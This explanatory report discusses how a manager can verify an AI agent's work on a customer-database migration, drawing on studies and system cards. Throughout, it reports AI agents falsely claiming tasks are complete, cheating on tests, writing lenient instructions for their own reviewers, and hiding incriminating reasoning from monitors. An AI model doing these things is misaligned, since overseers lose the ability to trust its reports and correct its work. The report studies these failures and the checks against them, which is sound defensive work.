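| Gemma3-12B | Report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up easily | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
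| Qwen3-8B | Report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average reduction is 40.6 percentage points, from about 57% to 16%. But the comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to the probe. An agent might improve just as much if the scaffold prompted it to check its evidence on every run, which would be far simpler. The measure also ignores agents that finish a task and say they haven't, so an agent that always reported failure would score a perfect 0%.

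It is also unclear what the probe detects. In Qwen3-8B's unfaithful runs, the probe's risk estimate was already high in the early stages, before the agent had reported anything. The impossible tasks came from Guo and colleagues and GPT-5.5 wrote the solvable ones, so the probe may partly be detecting the type of task or its wording. It can't be detecting only that, because honest admissions of failure on the impossible tasks counted as faithful.

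A company that rents a model over the internet normally can't see its activations, so the manager couldn't install such a probe herself unless her agent used an open model. Like confessions, a probe trained on these tasks may not help with compaction, because in them the failed tool call was usually still in the agent's history when it wrote its report.

### Developers' figures and outside figures

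The headline safety figures from AI companies mostly measure behaviour related to false completion claims, such as cheating or exceeding permissions. The table shows two of these figures alongside two outside measurements.

| Measured by | Behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target on a difficult or impossible task | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, GPT-6 Astra 0% |
| Anthropic | Cheating on impossible coding problems despite an instruction not to | Claude Opus 4.6 37.5%, Claude Mythos Preview 20% |
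| Gray Swan | Exploiting gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Falsely claiming a complete review, as a share of incomplete reviews | GPT-5.6 Sol 58%, Claude Opus 5 59% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is for the model without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The second comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, which *Section 4a* reproduces in part. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the results from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, but it also does testing with OpenAI.

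The rows measure different things, so a low number in one doesn't contradict a high number in another. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's card for that model and found honesty much improved, especially in agentic work. The later Claude Opus 5 still made false claims in more than half of its incomplete reviews. Perhaps Anthropic's tests didn't include folders of several hundred files. Broader safety verdicts are even less informative for the manager. Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, but that doesn't rule out losing 18,400 customers.

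The figures also depend on what a monitor can detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, so some of the reduction could come from misbehaviour that is harder to detect. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

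The newest OpenAI models show why cheating and reporting should be measured separately. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often in Gray Swan's test. But in OpenAI's evaluations, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

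## Which checks can confirm a subtask without relying on the agent's word?

To confirm that a particular subtask is done, the manager needs a check that would give a different result if the agent hadn't done the work. Neither training nor a developer's published figures can provide this. The agent also mustn't be able to pass the check by an easier route, such as writing "passed" in a file, so the manager should first ask who could have written or changed each piece of evidence.

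### Who controls the evidence

Auditors face the same problem, because they judge a company's accounts largely from documents that the company supplies. The international auditing standard ISA 500 gives them some rules of thumb. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the company, and if the auditor obtains it directly instead of asking someone about it. Applied to an agent, these rules suggest the following order, from weakest to strongest:

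1. The agent's statement that it has loaded the customers.
2. A file the agent wrote, such as a progress list or a test report. It is usually more specific than a message, but it comes from the same witness.
3. The trace. The scaffold records the tool results, so the agent can't normally change them, but the agent chose which tools to call and may have written the script whose output appears there.
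4. Records that another system keeps, such as the database server's own log of every write.
5. A fresh test of the work, run by someone else.

A database entry that the agent writes is only the agent's claim, though it is easy to mistake for better evidence. Advani also examined AppWorld, where some agents finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a supervisor's database. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had recorded "success". The models are old (GPT-4o is among them), but the point about database entries still holds.

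A trace can also be false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

This order of reliability has exceptions, as ISA 500 notes for audit evidence. If the company's nightly script counts only active customers, its count is independent of the agent but less useful than an accurate trace that mentions a file of rejected records.

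### Looking at the final state

The most direct check is to inspect what the agent worked on. Advani describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has updated her reservation and refunded $686 to her card, when the airline's database has no record of this. A program that compares the final database with the correct one will catch the false claim, however convincing the message.

False claims also seem rarer when someone else can see the result. They made up 45% of failures in Advani's airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can look at the phone. Telecom was the only domain of this kind, so the difference could have another cause.

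For subtask 17 of the migration, which loads the customers, the data team could proceed like this:

1. Before the load, it seals the copy of the old customer table and computes a checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, for every other table in the new database.
2. When the agent reports that it is done, the team suspends the agent's write access, so that nothing changes during the check.
3. The team's script reads the copy and the new table from its own account and lists every row that is in one but not the other.
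4. The script computes the checksums again.
5. The subtask passes if the list is empty and the checksums haven't changed.

If the import tool has skipped the 18,400 customers without an email address, the list will contain exactly those customers, so the team can also see what went wrong.

A passed check shows what was in the tables at that moment. It doesn't show how the data got there, whether the old records were correct, or whether the agent left a second copy of the customer records on another server.

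### Testing the check itself

The data team's script can be wrong too. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) includes some useful rules for writing such checks. It introduces 105 long tasks for agents that work by typing commands. An AI agent carried out each part of a task before writing the instructions and checks for that part.

A check should test the result by running the software that uses it. In one task, an agent has to install a plugin for pppd, a program that manages network connections. A check that only looked for the file would pass once the agent had copied the plugin into the right folder, even if pppd couldn't use it. The task's check instead starts pppd and looks for its message that the plugin has loaded.

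A check should also fail when the work, or just its key step, is missing. The key step is the one where the usual approach goes wrong in this particular system, possibly without an error. Let V(e) be 1 if the check passes on a system in state e, and 0 if it fails. A sound check then satisfies

V(before) = 0, V(without key step) = 0, V(complete) = 1

where "without key step" is the state after someone has done everything else.

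Several of the other rules address evidence the agent could fake. For example, if the task requires a restart, the check must find a trace that the software itself keeps, such as a later start time. A file the agent writes about the restart "is not evidence". An event that leaves no trace can't be a deliverable. This rule is strict, but it would improve many plans. "Warn the shop staff before the switch", for instance, becomes checkable if the plan requires the warning to go through the company's mail server.

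Huang and colleagues tested their checks by replaying correct solutions with parts removed. The checks correctly failed before the work began in 601 of 602 cases, and without the key step in 598 of 604. They detected that a required event, such as a restart, was missing slightly less often (158 of 165). These are good results, but the agent that wrote the checks also marked the key steps, so the results don't show how often the checks would miss a fault the agent hadn't thought of.

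The data team can do the same rehearsal with small test tables. Here are four possible checks of the customer load and the results they would give.

| State of the new table | Import ended without a fatal error | Same number of rows | Same set of customer numbers | Same rows, including repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing loaded yet | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Customers without an email address skipped | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
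| Email addresses invented for them | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| One of two customers who share a number lost | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Faithful copy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The fourth row matters because 300 customers share a number with someone else. A script that compares customer numbers and ignores repeats would not detect the loss of one customer in such a pair. The rehearsal also needs the faithful copy, to show whether the check wrongly rejects correct work.

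### Tests the agent can't see or edit

An agent that can edit a test can make it pass without doing the work, and one that can read it may do only what the test covers. Huang and colleagues therefore give the agent the instructions but not the checks. Their system deletes the checks for each part of the task before the next part begins, and doesn't tell the agent its grade.

The team can hide a test from the agent but should still state the requirements. Huang and colleagues insist that the instructions state every file path, port and account name that a check relies on. The instructions leave out how to overcome the task's difficulties. The manager can likewise tell the agent that every address must match without saying which addresses the team will check.

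Secrecy matters most when a test examines only a sample. Suppose the data team picks n customers at random from the old table and looks for them in the new one. If a share m of all customers is missing, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

(1 − m)^n

With 18,400 of the 1,200,000 customers missing, m is 1.5%. A sample of 100 would include none of the missing customers 21% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 1% of the time. But if only 300 customers were missing, a sample of 300 would include none of them 93% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't know which customers are in the sample, since it could otherwise make sure that those customers arrived.

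The sample has to come from the old table. A sample from the new table would contain only customers whose records had been transferred, so it could reveal wrong addresses but not missing customers.

A check that compares all 1,200,000 records doesn't need to be secret, because the agent can pass it only by copying every record correctly. The agent just has to be unable to tamper with it. Hidden tests are much more important for code, because a program can usually receive too many different inputs to test them all.

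### When the tests are wrong

AI developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, to compare their models' coding ability. Each problem comes with hidden tests based on the original human-written fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to the news site The Decoder, at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

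OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

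OpenAI found four main kinds of fault, all of which could occur in the migration:

| Fault | How it could look in the migration |
|---|---|
| The test is too strict | The script demands that customers appear in the same order as before |
| The instructions omit something that the test requires | The script looks for a table of changes that nobody asked for |
| The test covers too little | The script compares only active customers |
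| The instructions are misleading | The plan says "clean up the addresses", and the script rejects any change to them |

The engineers and the investigator agents disagreed most about tests that cover too little. Engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Of the four problems, it is the worst for a manager, because a test that covers too little can let faulty work pass, while the other three mostly cause failures that somebody will investigate.

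Passing a test doesn't show that the test is sound. The best models now pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all its tasks are both broken and passed, even if the models solve every sound one.

Even sound tests miss much of what people want from code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 human-written changes, but the reviewers would have accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests were still not good enough to accept.

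Some rejections were for untidy code or for breaking a project's conventions, which a manager might tolerate. Others were for changes that broke something else or didn't solve the problem, real faults that the tests had missed. The models METR tested date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to the reviewers, so the proportion may well be lower now.

METR also had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 problems. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. A flawed test can also reject a change that is wrong anyway.

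Huang and colleagues try to keep their checks from being too strict by ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters and accepting both readings of an ambiguous requirement. Even so, all six models failed 29 of the 90 tasks that have results from every model. Each task has a solution that passes, but some checks may still reject other valid solutions.

### Running the work again

If the agent's output is supposed to come from a script, someone else can run the script. This takes four steps:

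1. Collect the script and its original inputs.
2. Set up a clean machine that the agent has never used.
3. Run the script there from the beginning.
4. Compare the output with what the agent delivered.

Huang and colleagues accept a task only if its reference solution passes when their system replays it in a fresh environment without network access. This ensures that the solution doesn't depend on changes the agent made by hand. In the migration, the data team could load Saturday's copy into an empty database on a spare server and rerun the agent's script there. A result that matches the delivered table would show that the script produces it, and that the agent neither made up the output nor repaired it by hand.

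Re-running a script is a good way to catch invented results but a poor way to catch mistakes in the method, because a script that skips 18,400 customers will skip them again. To catch those mistakes, somebody has to produce the result in a different way, as the data team does with its own queries in subtask 4. Even this can fail if both sides misunderstand a rule in the same way.

Some work can't be repeated safely to check that it was done. For example, a team can't safely resend emails to customers to find out whether the first batch went out, so it has to rely on the mail server's log.

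### Formal proof

A formal proof is the only one of these methods that can cover every possible case. Lean, a widely used system for writing such proofs, works as follows:

1. Someone writes the claim as a precise statement in Lean's language.
2. The agent writes a proof of it.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.
4. A person confirms that the statement expresses the intended claim, and that the proof doesn't assume anything extra.

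Lean's kernel rejects any proof with a gap in it, so checking a proof this way doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unpublished model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal versions could contain errors. A Lean check removes that risk for the formal statement, but it doesn't establish that the formal statement is the same theorem as the one in the manuscript.

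A statement in Lean can look right to someone used to ordinary arithmetic but mean something else. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose an agent proves that, after the import, every customer in the new table is identical to a customer in the old one. This would be true even if the import had skipped 18,400 customers or loaded none at all. The manager also needs proof that every customer in the old table is in the new one.

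It is risky for the manager to let a model translate a statement into Lean without reading the result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. The rate may differ on other benchmarks and for Lean, but a proof of a mistranslated statement would give the manager false confidence.

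A proof also concerns a program as its author has described it, so it wouldn't reveal that the server had run out of disk space halfway through the import. For the migration, comparing the two tables takes less work and gives the manager more information. Proof makes more sense for code that will run millions of times on unpredictable inputs, especially if the statement being proved is short enough for a person to read carefully.

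### Correct results reached the wrong way

An agent can break the rules along the way and still pass any check of the finished work. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this *corrupt success*. They had three models handle simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. A run normally counts as a success if it meets the benchmark's criteria for the outcome. They added six conditions, requiring the agent to follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, do what it said it had done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

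| Model | Shop: success | Shop: success and all six conditions | Airline: success | Airline: success and all six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. In the shop setting, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking when only outcomes counted, but lower once the conditions applied.

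GPT-5 judged whether the runs, including its own, met the conditions. Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline cases it had marked as corrupt and agreed with about 94% to 95% of them. That is reassuring, but this check can't reveal violations that GPT-5 missed. The measure counts a misquoted rule as heavily as an unauthorised payment, so it doesn't show how much harm the violations would have done.

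A few of the runs counted as successes by accident. Sometimes the simulated customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried it out. Huang and colleagues require a check to fail before the work is done, and such a check would not have passed these runs.

Other benchmarks also find violations in many runs with good outcomes. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs achieved every required outcome, but 254 of those broke at least one procedural rule, including 164 in which the agent lacked a necessary permission. Across all runs, the most common permission failure was exchanging a patient's information without consent. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which checked requirements such as asking for confirmation before acting, found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfectly scored runs by Claude 3.5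 Sonnet, a much older model.

The migration agent might upload the customer table to an outside service to convert its format, then download the result and load it. Every row would match, but the company would have disclosed 1,200,000 people's addresses to a third party. To detect the disclosure, the data team has to look at what the agent did. The firewall's log of outgoing connections is the best evidence because the agent can't edit it, and the trace can show why the agent connected to the service.

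### Following a claim back to its evidence

The trace of a job lasting several days is far too long for the manager to read. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, present a system that lets a reviewer start from a single claim and work backwards. It builds a map of the trace in stages:

1. Software copies the transcript unchanged and turns each message, tool call and result into a record. It flags entries that it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them.
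2. A separate AI model groups the records into units, such as a command with its output, and the units into phases, such as inspecting, executing or validating.
3. The same model draws labelled links between them. A script *produces* a table, a test *checks* the script, and the table *supports* a claim.
4. The reviewer picks a claim, follows the links back, and opens the original records.

In one of the two examples, an agent added a function to a software library for analysing networks. After its first tests passed, the agent looked at how similar functions handle missing data, added a safeguard and wrote a test for the safeguard. The final report mentions one passing test run, but the map shows which test covered which behaviour.

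The migration agent claims that it has moved all 1,200,000 customers. If the manager followed the links back from this claim, she would reach the import tool's message that it had processed 1,200,000 records, and then the export file. No link leads to the new table, because the agent never counted the customers in it. She would also see a file of rejected records that the import produced and nothing used. This doesn't prove that customers are missing, but it shows that the agent had no evidence that they had arrived. The data team's script can then determine whether any are missing.

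Kim and colleagues present the two examples but don't measure how accurate the maps are. Only the records in the first stage follow fixed rules, and the model that draws the links can get them wrong. It could easily treat the import tool's message as support for the claim, as the migration agent did. The manager should open the original record before she accepts a link, especially if the step can't be undone.

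*Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a stricter way to tie a claim to its source. Each claim comes with a receipt that identifies where the agent made it, the evidence behind it, the run it came from, and the version of the source the agent had access to. An auditor's software rebuilds all of this from stored data and accepts the receipt only if every part matches. This should expose a made-up tool result, because there would be nothing to rebuild it from. But the import tool did print that it had processed 1,200,000 records, so a receipt for that message would be valid even though 18,400 customers are missing.

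## Can another AI model check the work?

A trace of several days' work is too long for the manager to read, and no script can check whether the letter to customers is friendly. An AI checker could read both in minutes, but it helps the manager only if it rejects work that the agent has wrongly reported as finished. Advani tested five models on this, and they did only a little better than guessing.

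### Advani's test

In Advani's 9,876 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company, agents from eight model families failed 1,730 times. A program labelled a failure as a false claim of success if the agent's closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and none such as "unable to process". It labelled 616 failures this way. The program was more accurate than GPT-5 at this task. A person who read 200 of the labelled failures agreed with the program on 91.5% of them and with GPT-5 on 83.5%.

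Advani then had five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) check a sample of 295 conversations. Each model judged whether the agent had completed the task and rated its own confidence in that judgment. Advani converted these answers into a suspicion score.

The measure of success is *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one false claim and one real success at random, and let s be the checker's suspicion score for each. Then

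AUROC = P(s_false > s_real) + ½ P(s_false = s_real)

The score is the chance that the checker rates the false claim as more suspicious than the true one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect checker scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The table shows the best result for each way of presenting the conversation.

| What the checker received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 0.58 |
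| The conversation without the agent's last message | 0.64 |
| The conversation and a checklist of five criteria | 0.58 |
| Only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results | 0.61 |
| The conversation and an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.59 |
| The conversation and the benchmark's own description of the correct actions | 0.63 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score in every row, but even at 0.64 it would pick the wrong conversation from a pair more than a third of the time. The last row is the most surprising, because comparing a conversation with a list of correct actions is almost clerical work. That test is also the one most worth repeating with a current model.

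Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers that count the words and word pairs in a conversation and learn which ones tend to accompany false claims. On tasks that weren't in the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Part of this result could be circular, since every labelled false claim contains one of the listed phrases by definition, while a real success doesn't have to. But removing the 30 most useful words and phrases made almost no difference, and a classifier that wasn't given the closing message did nearly as well as one given only that message.

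Advani also reports that if a company flags 10% of conversations for human review, a classifier finds 72% of the false claims and the best AI checker finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the AI checker because the published precision figures imply that about 45% of the conversations in its sample contained false claims, compared with 7% in the classifier's sample. Even a perfect checker that flagged 10% of the conversations could find at most 22% of the false claims in a sample with a 45% rate. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false claims, so the AUROC scores of 0.64 for the AI checker and 0.83 for the classifier are a better comparison.

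A classifier would be little use to the manager anyway. One trained on airline conversations and tested on the shop's, or the other way round, scored no more than about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. The migration has 40 subtasks and might produce one or two false claims, which is too few to adapt a classifier this way. A company whose agents answer thousands of similar customers every week is in a much better position to train one.

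### What the app tasks measure

Advani repeated the test on the 1,879 failed AppWorld runs, in which agents used simulated apps for shopping, payments and email. The labels come from the agents' own database entries, so they don't depend on anyone's wording. The agents (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) are now outdated, and their rate of false claims is weak evidence about current ones.

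All 1,879 runs here had failed, and the AUROC measures how well a method separates failures that the agent called successes from failures that it admitted. The best AI checker scored 0.54, and a classifier that read only the sequence of calls to the apps scored 0.95 on unseen tasks. A perfect checker would reject both kinds of failure with equal confidence and score about 0.5, so the 0.54 doesn't show that AI checkers did worse here than in the customer-service test. The classifier's 0.95 shows that it can predict what the agent will write in the database, but that can be read from the database directly.

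A score well below 0.5 is informative, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 when its instructions included a reminder that an agent can't change anything just by reading data, which means it was systematically less suspicious of false claims than of honest failures.

### Why the checkers were fooled

The same thing happened in customer service, where the checkers' AUROC for distinguishing false claims from honest failures was between 0.18 and 0.30. Advani attributes this to the checkers treating confident wording as a sign of completed work. An agent that writes "I'm unable to process this refund" appears to have failed, while one that announces a refund appears to have succeeded, even if the database contains no refund.

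A small experiment supports this. GPT-4o took conversations in which an agent had failed and honestly said so, and rewrote only the closing messages so that they confidently claimed success. The new wording alone was enough to change the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as checkers, in 11 of 45 cases each, or about a quarter. The classifier was no more robust, changing its verdict in 10 of 50 cases.

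But wording can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results, the best checker still scored only 0.61, so it was using the evidence poorly. In the app tasks, which had no closing message, Advani suggests that checkers took long, complicated sequences of calls as a sign of progress, even if none of the calls changed anything. That is plausible, but no experiment tested it.

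If agents are less likely to make false claims when someone else can see the result, the manager could avoid some of this problem. But the 3% rate in telecom, where the customer can look at the phone, doesn't prove that a second observer keeps agents honest, and Advani rightly treats this as a hypothesis. Fixing a phone differs from refunding a ticket in many other ways. The labels may also explain part of the difference, because many of the phrases concern refunds, orders and reservations, so "your mobile data should work now" wouldn't have counted as a claim of success. The program left 18% of telecom failures unclassified, but even if all of those were false claims, the rate would be 21%, less than half the rate for the airline.

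### Reviewers who believe the write-up

Advani's checkers read the record of a conversation. On longer tasks, a checker usually also reads the agent's account of what it has achieved, which gives the agent more opportunity to persuade the checker.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, regularly has one AI model review another's work. He finds that it helps. On fairly straightforward work, a reviewer gives a reasonable picture if he tells it to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. But he describes four recurring problems:

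- An agent that starts its own reviewer sometimes writes instructions that lead to a much less critical review.
- A write-up sometimes convinces the reviewer that the agent has achieved something it hasn't. Occasionally this happened even though the reviewer's instructions were to look for the exact type of cheating that the agent had used.
- The reviewer's opinion of the work can have surprisingly little to do with actual progress, partly because runs that cheat accomplish less but look better.
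- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody tells them to look for it and which kind to look for.

The third problem can make a reviewer worse than having none. Suppose the manager has five agents attempt the same subtask and asks a reviewer to choose the best result. If one agent has cheated, its work may well look the best, so the reviewer is more likely to choose it than the manager would be if she picked at random.

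In one of Greenblatt's projects, several runs competed to improve a score, and he asked a model to combine their approaches and describe the differences. The model didn't clearly point out that one approach was blatant cheating, and he wasted time on the combined version. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately said there had been some. So a reviewer, like the agent, can leave out information it has.

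Agents also argue with their reviewers. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, Greenblatt's agents would reply that it was a documented limitation, or that they had run out of time, even though there was no time limit. These excuses often satisfied AI reviewers. In the migration, the agent might report that it had "excluded 18,400 legacy records with incomplete contact data". The subtask would still be incomplete, because the approved plan requires every customer to be in the new table, even though the number is correct and the exclusion sounds sensible.

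These are again one person's impressions, without rates, but they suggest some easy precautions. The manager or her data team should write the checker's instructions, since an agent that has learned to aim for the appearance of success shouldn't decide how strictly its work is reviewed. The instructions should include the acceptance criteria from the approved plan, list the likely failures (skipped records, invented values, altered tests), and state that documenting a gap doesn't resolve it.

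### Two designs that hide the agent's story

Two systems published in the summer of 2026 go further and withhold part of the agent's account from the checker. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, built a scaffold for agents that operate ordinary desktop programs. The scaffold keeps a list of requirements for the task, and each one is pending, verified or invalidated. The work goes round a loop:

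1. A *planner* reads the list and chooses the next subgoal.
2. An *actor* clicks, types or runs commands to achieve it.
3. A *verifier* looks at the result and decides whether to change the status of any requirement. If the screen doesn't settle the question, it can run one read-only check, for instance of the values in a spreadsheet. A clear result from that check overrides its visual impression.
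4. The planner continues from the updated list.

The planner and the actor can't mark anything as verified. When the planner reports that the whole task is done and the verifier accepts the report, a final *auditor* tries to disprove it. The auditor receives the user's original request, recent screenshots, a text description of the screen, the verifier's criteria and the evidence that the verifier accepted. It doesn't receive the planner's reasoning, the steps of the plan or any notes on strategy. If the request and the verifier's criteria conflict, the request takes priority.

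In one example, the agent had to fill in the host cities of three conferences over seven years, 21 cells in all. The auditor rejected a claim that the task was done when only 8 cells were full, and accepted it once all 21 were.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the roles differently. A *manager* (an AI model, unlike the manager of the migration) writes a contract for one subtask, with a goal, acceptance criteria and limits. An *executor* does the work in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier rounds beyond what the system gives it. An *auditor*, also in a fresh session, then inspects the files, programs and screens. It can use the executor's final report to find the relevant files, but it doesn't get the trace or the executor's reasoning.

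The manager in this system can't look at the computer, so its only information about progress comes from the auditor's reports. The manager may mark work as complete only if the auditor found it complete and found no sign of tampering. If the auditor changes a relevant file, even to fix a mistake, the system records a violation and the report doesn't count as evidence of completion. This rule prevents the auditor from repairing the work and then approving its own repair.

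When a contract is long, the auditor checks part of it each round. In one task, the agent had to compile the database program SQLite so that it records which lines of its code run. The contract covered where the source code came from, where the agent built the program, whether the recording worked, whether other programs could find the result, and whether the original archive was still intact. The manager moved on only after the auditor had checked that round's conditions.

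### Did the checker make the difference?

Both systems improved results, sometimes by a lot.

| System and model | Tasks | Without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructAgent, Qwen3.5-27B | Desktop programs (OSWorld-Verified) | 31.6% | 62.2% |
| StructAgent, MiniMax-M3 | Desktop programs (OSWorld-Verified) | 75.2% | 78.9% |
| LongHorizon-Harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus | Desktop programs and commands together (WeaveBench) | 51.8% | 80.7% |
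| LongHorizon-Harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus | Command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 69.7% | 77.2% |

None of these rows isolates the checker's effect, because each system also splits the task into smaller pieces, keeps a tidy record of progress and gives the agent more chances to recover from a mistake. Any of these could explain the gain. Wu and colleagues also ran Agent S3, an existing scaffold without the rule about who may mark progress. It reached 60.2% with the same Qwen model, so most of StructAgent's improvement is possible without that rule.

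Another weakness of the WeaveBench result is that an AI checker, Claude Opus 4.7, did the scoring. LongHorizon-Harness pushes the agent to collect screenshots and other evidence, which may reflect better work but might also raise the score even when the work is no better. The Terminal-Bench result is more reliable because hidden tests decide whether a run succeeded, and the gain there is smaller. Ma and colleagues also report gains on OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of desktop tasks, but in those comparisons only the agents in their system could run commands.

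A fair test of the checker would replace its verdict with the agent's own claim and keep everything else the same. Neither team reports such a test. The closest is one that compared the verdicts of StructAgent's verifier with those of the benchmark's own scoring program on 354 finished runs. The verifier recognised 81% of the completed tasks, while a version that saw only screenshots recognised 67%. Checking files and spreadsheets directly therefore made the verifier less likely to reject completed tasks.

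They didn't make the verifier noticeably harder to fool. The reported scores imply that about 28% of the runs it accepted had in fact failed, much the same as with screenshots alone. A manager about to delete the old database needs this rate to be much lower. The final auditor might have caught some of these runs, but the test didn't include it. The team also examined 83 failed runs from the same model and attributed 30% of them mainly to the verifier.

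Checking also costs money. The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness used between 19% and 38% of all tokens, depending on the benchmark. Compared with the plain agent, total token use was 2.3 times as high on WeaveBench but 24% lower on Terminal-Bench, so catching mistakes early can sometimes save more tokens than checking uses.

### Newer checkers

Advani's checkers date from 2025 or earlier, and later results are more encouraging. In *OpenComputer* (2026), people judged 120 completed computer tasks, and an AI checker that first picked out the relevant steps in the trace reached the same verdict on 95 of them. Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to judge tasks on websites. It agreed with people on 129 of 150, wrongly accepting 7 and wrongly rejecting 14.

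We can't compare these agreement rates, 79% and 86%, with an AUROC. The agents in Advani's customer-service data succeeded 82% of the time, so a checker that accepted everything would be right 82% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5. The newer tests also use different tasks, and none repeats Advani's test. These tests give some reason to doubt that 0.64 is a ceiling for current models, but they don't overturn his result.

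They do support his practical advice to check the state of the system directly when the stakes are high. In *OpenComputer*, a program that read the application's state agreed with people on 113 of the 120 tasks, 18 more than the AI checker did. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items (97% against 92%), but one wrong item can make the verdict on a whole task wrong.

The newest checkers also make recognisable mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined errors by models including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some accepted partial evidence as proof that the agent had met the whole requirement. Others added requirements of their own, such as a particular wording. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes similar errors in phone-app tasks, where checkers accepted partly finished tasks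 or overlooked a condition such as "cheapest".

### What makes a checker independent

A checker should at least start in a separate session, because an agent that checks its own work can still see its earlier conclusions. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten command-line agents. They tried to verify their finished solutions more than 99% of the time and were right in about 93% of the cases where they found an error, but many wrong solutions still passed the check. The manager should therefore take failures in an agent's own tests seriously but be only slightly reassured by passes. A separate session removes the agent's earlier reasoning, but Greenblatt's reviewers also had separate sessions, and the write-ups still persuaded them.

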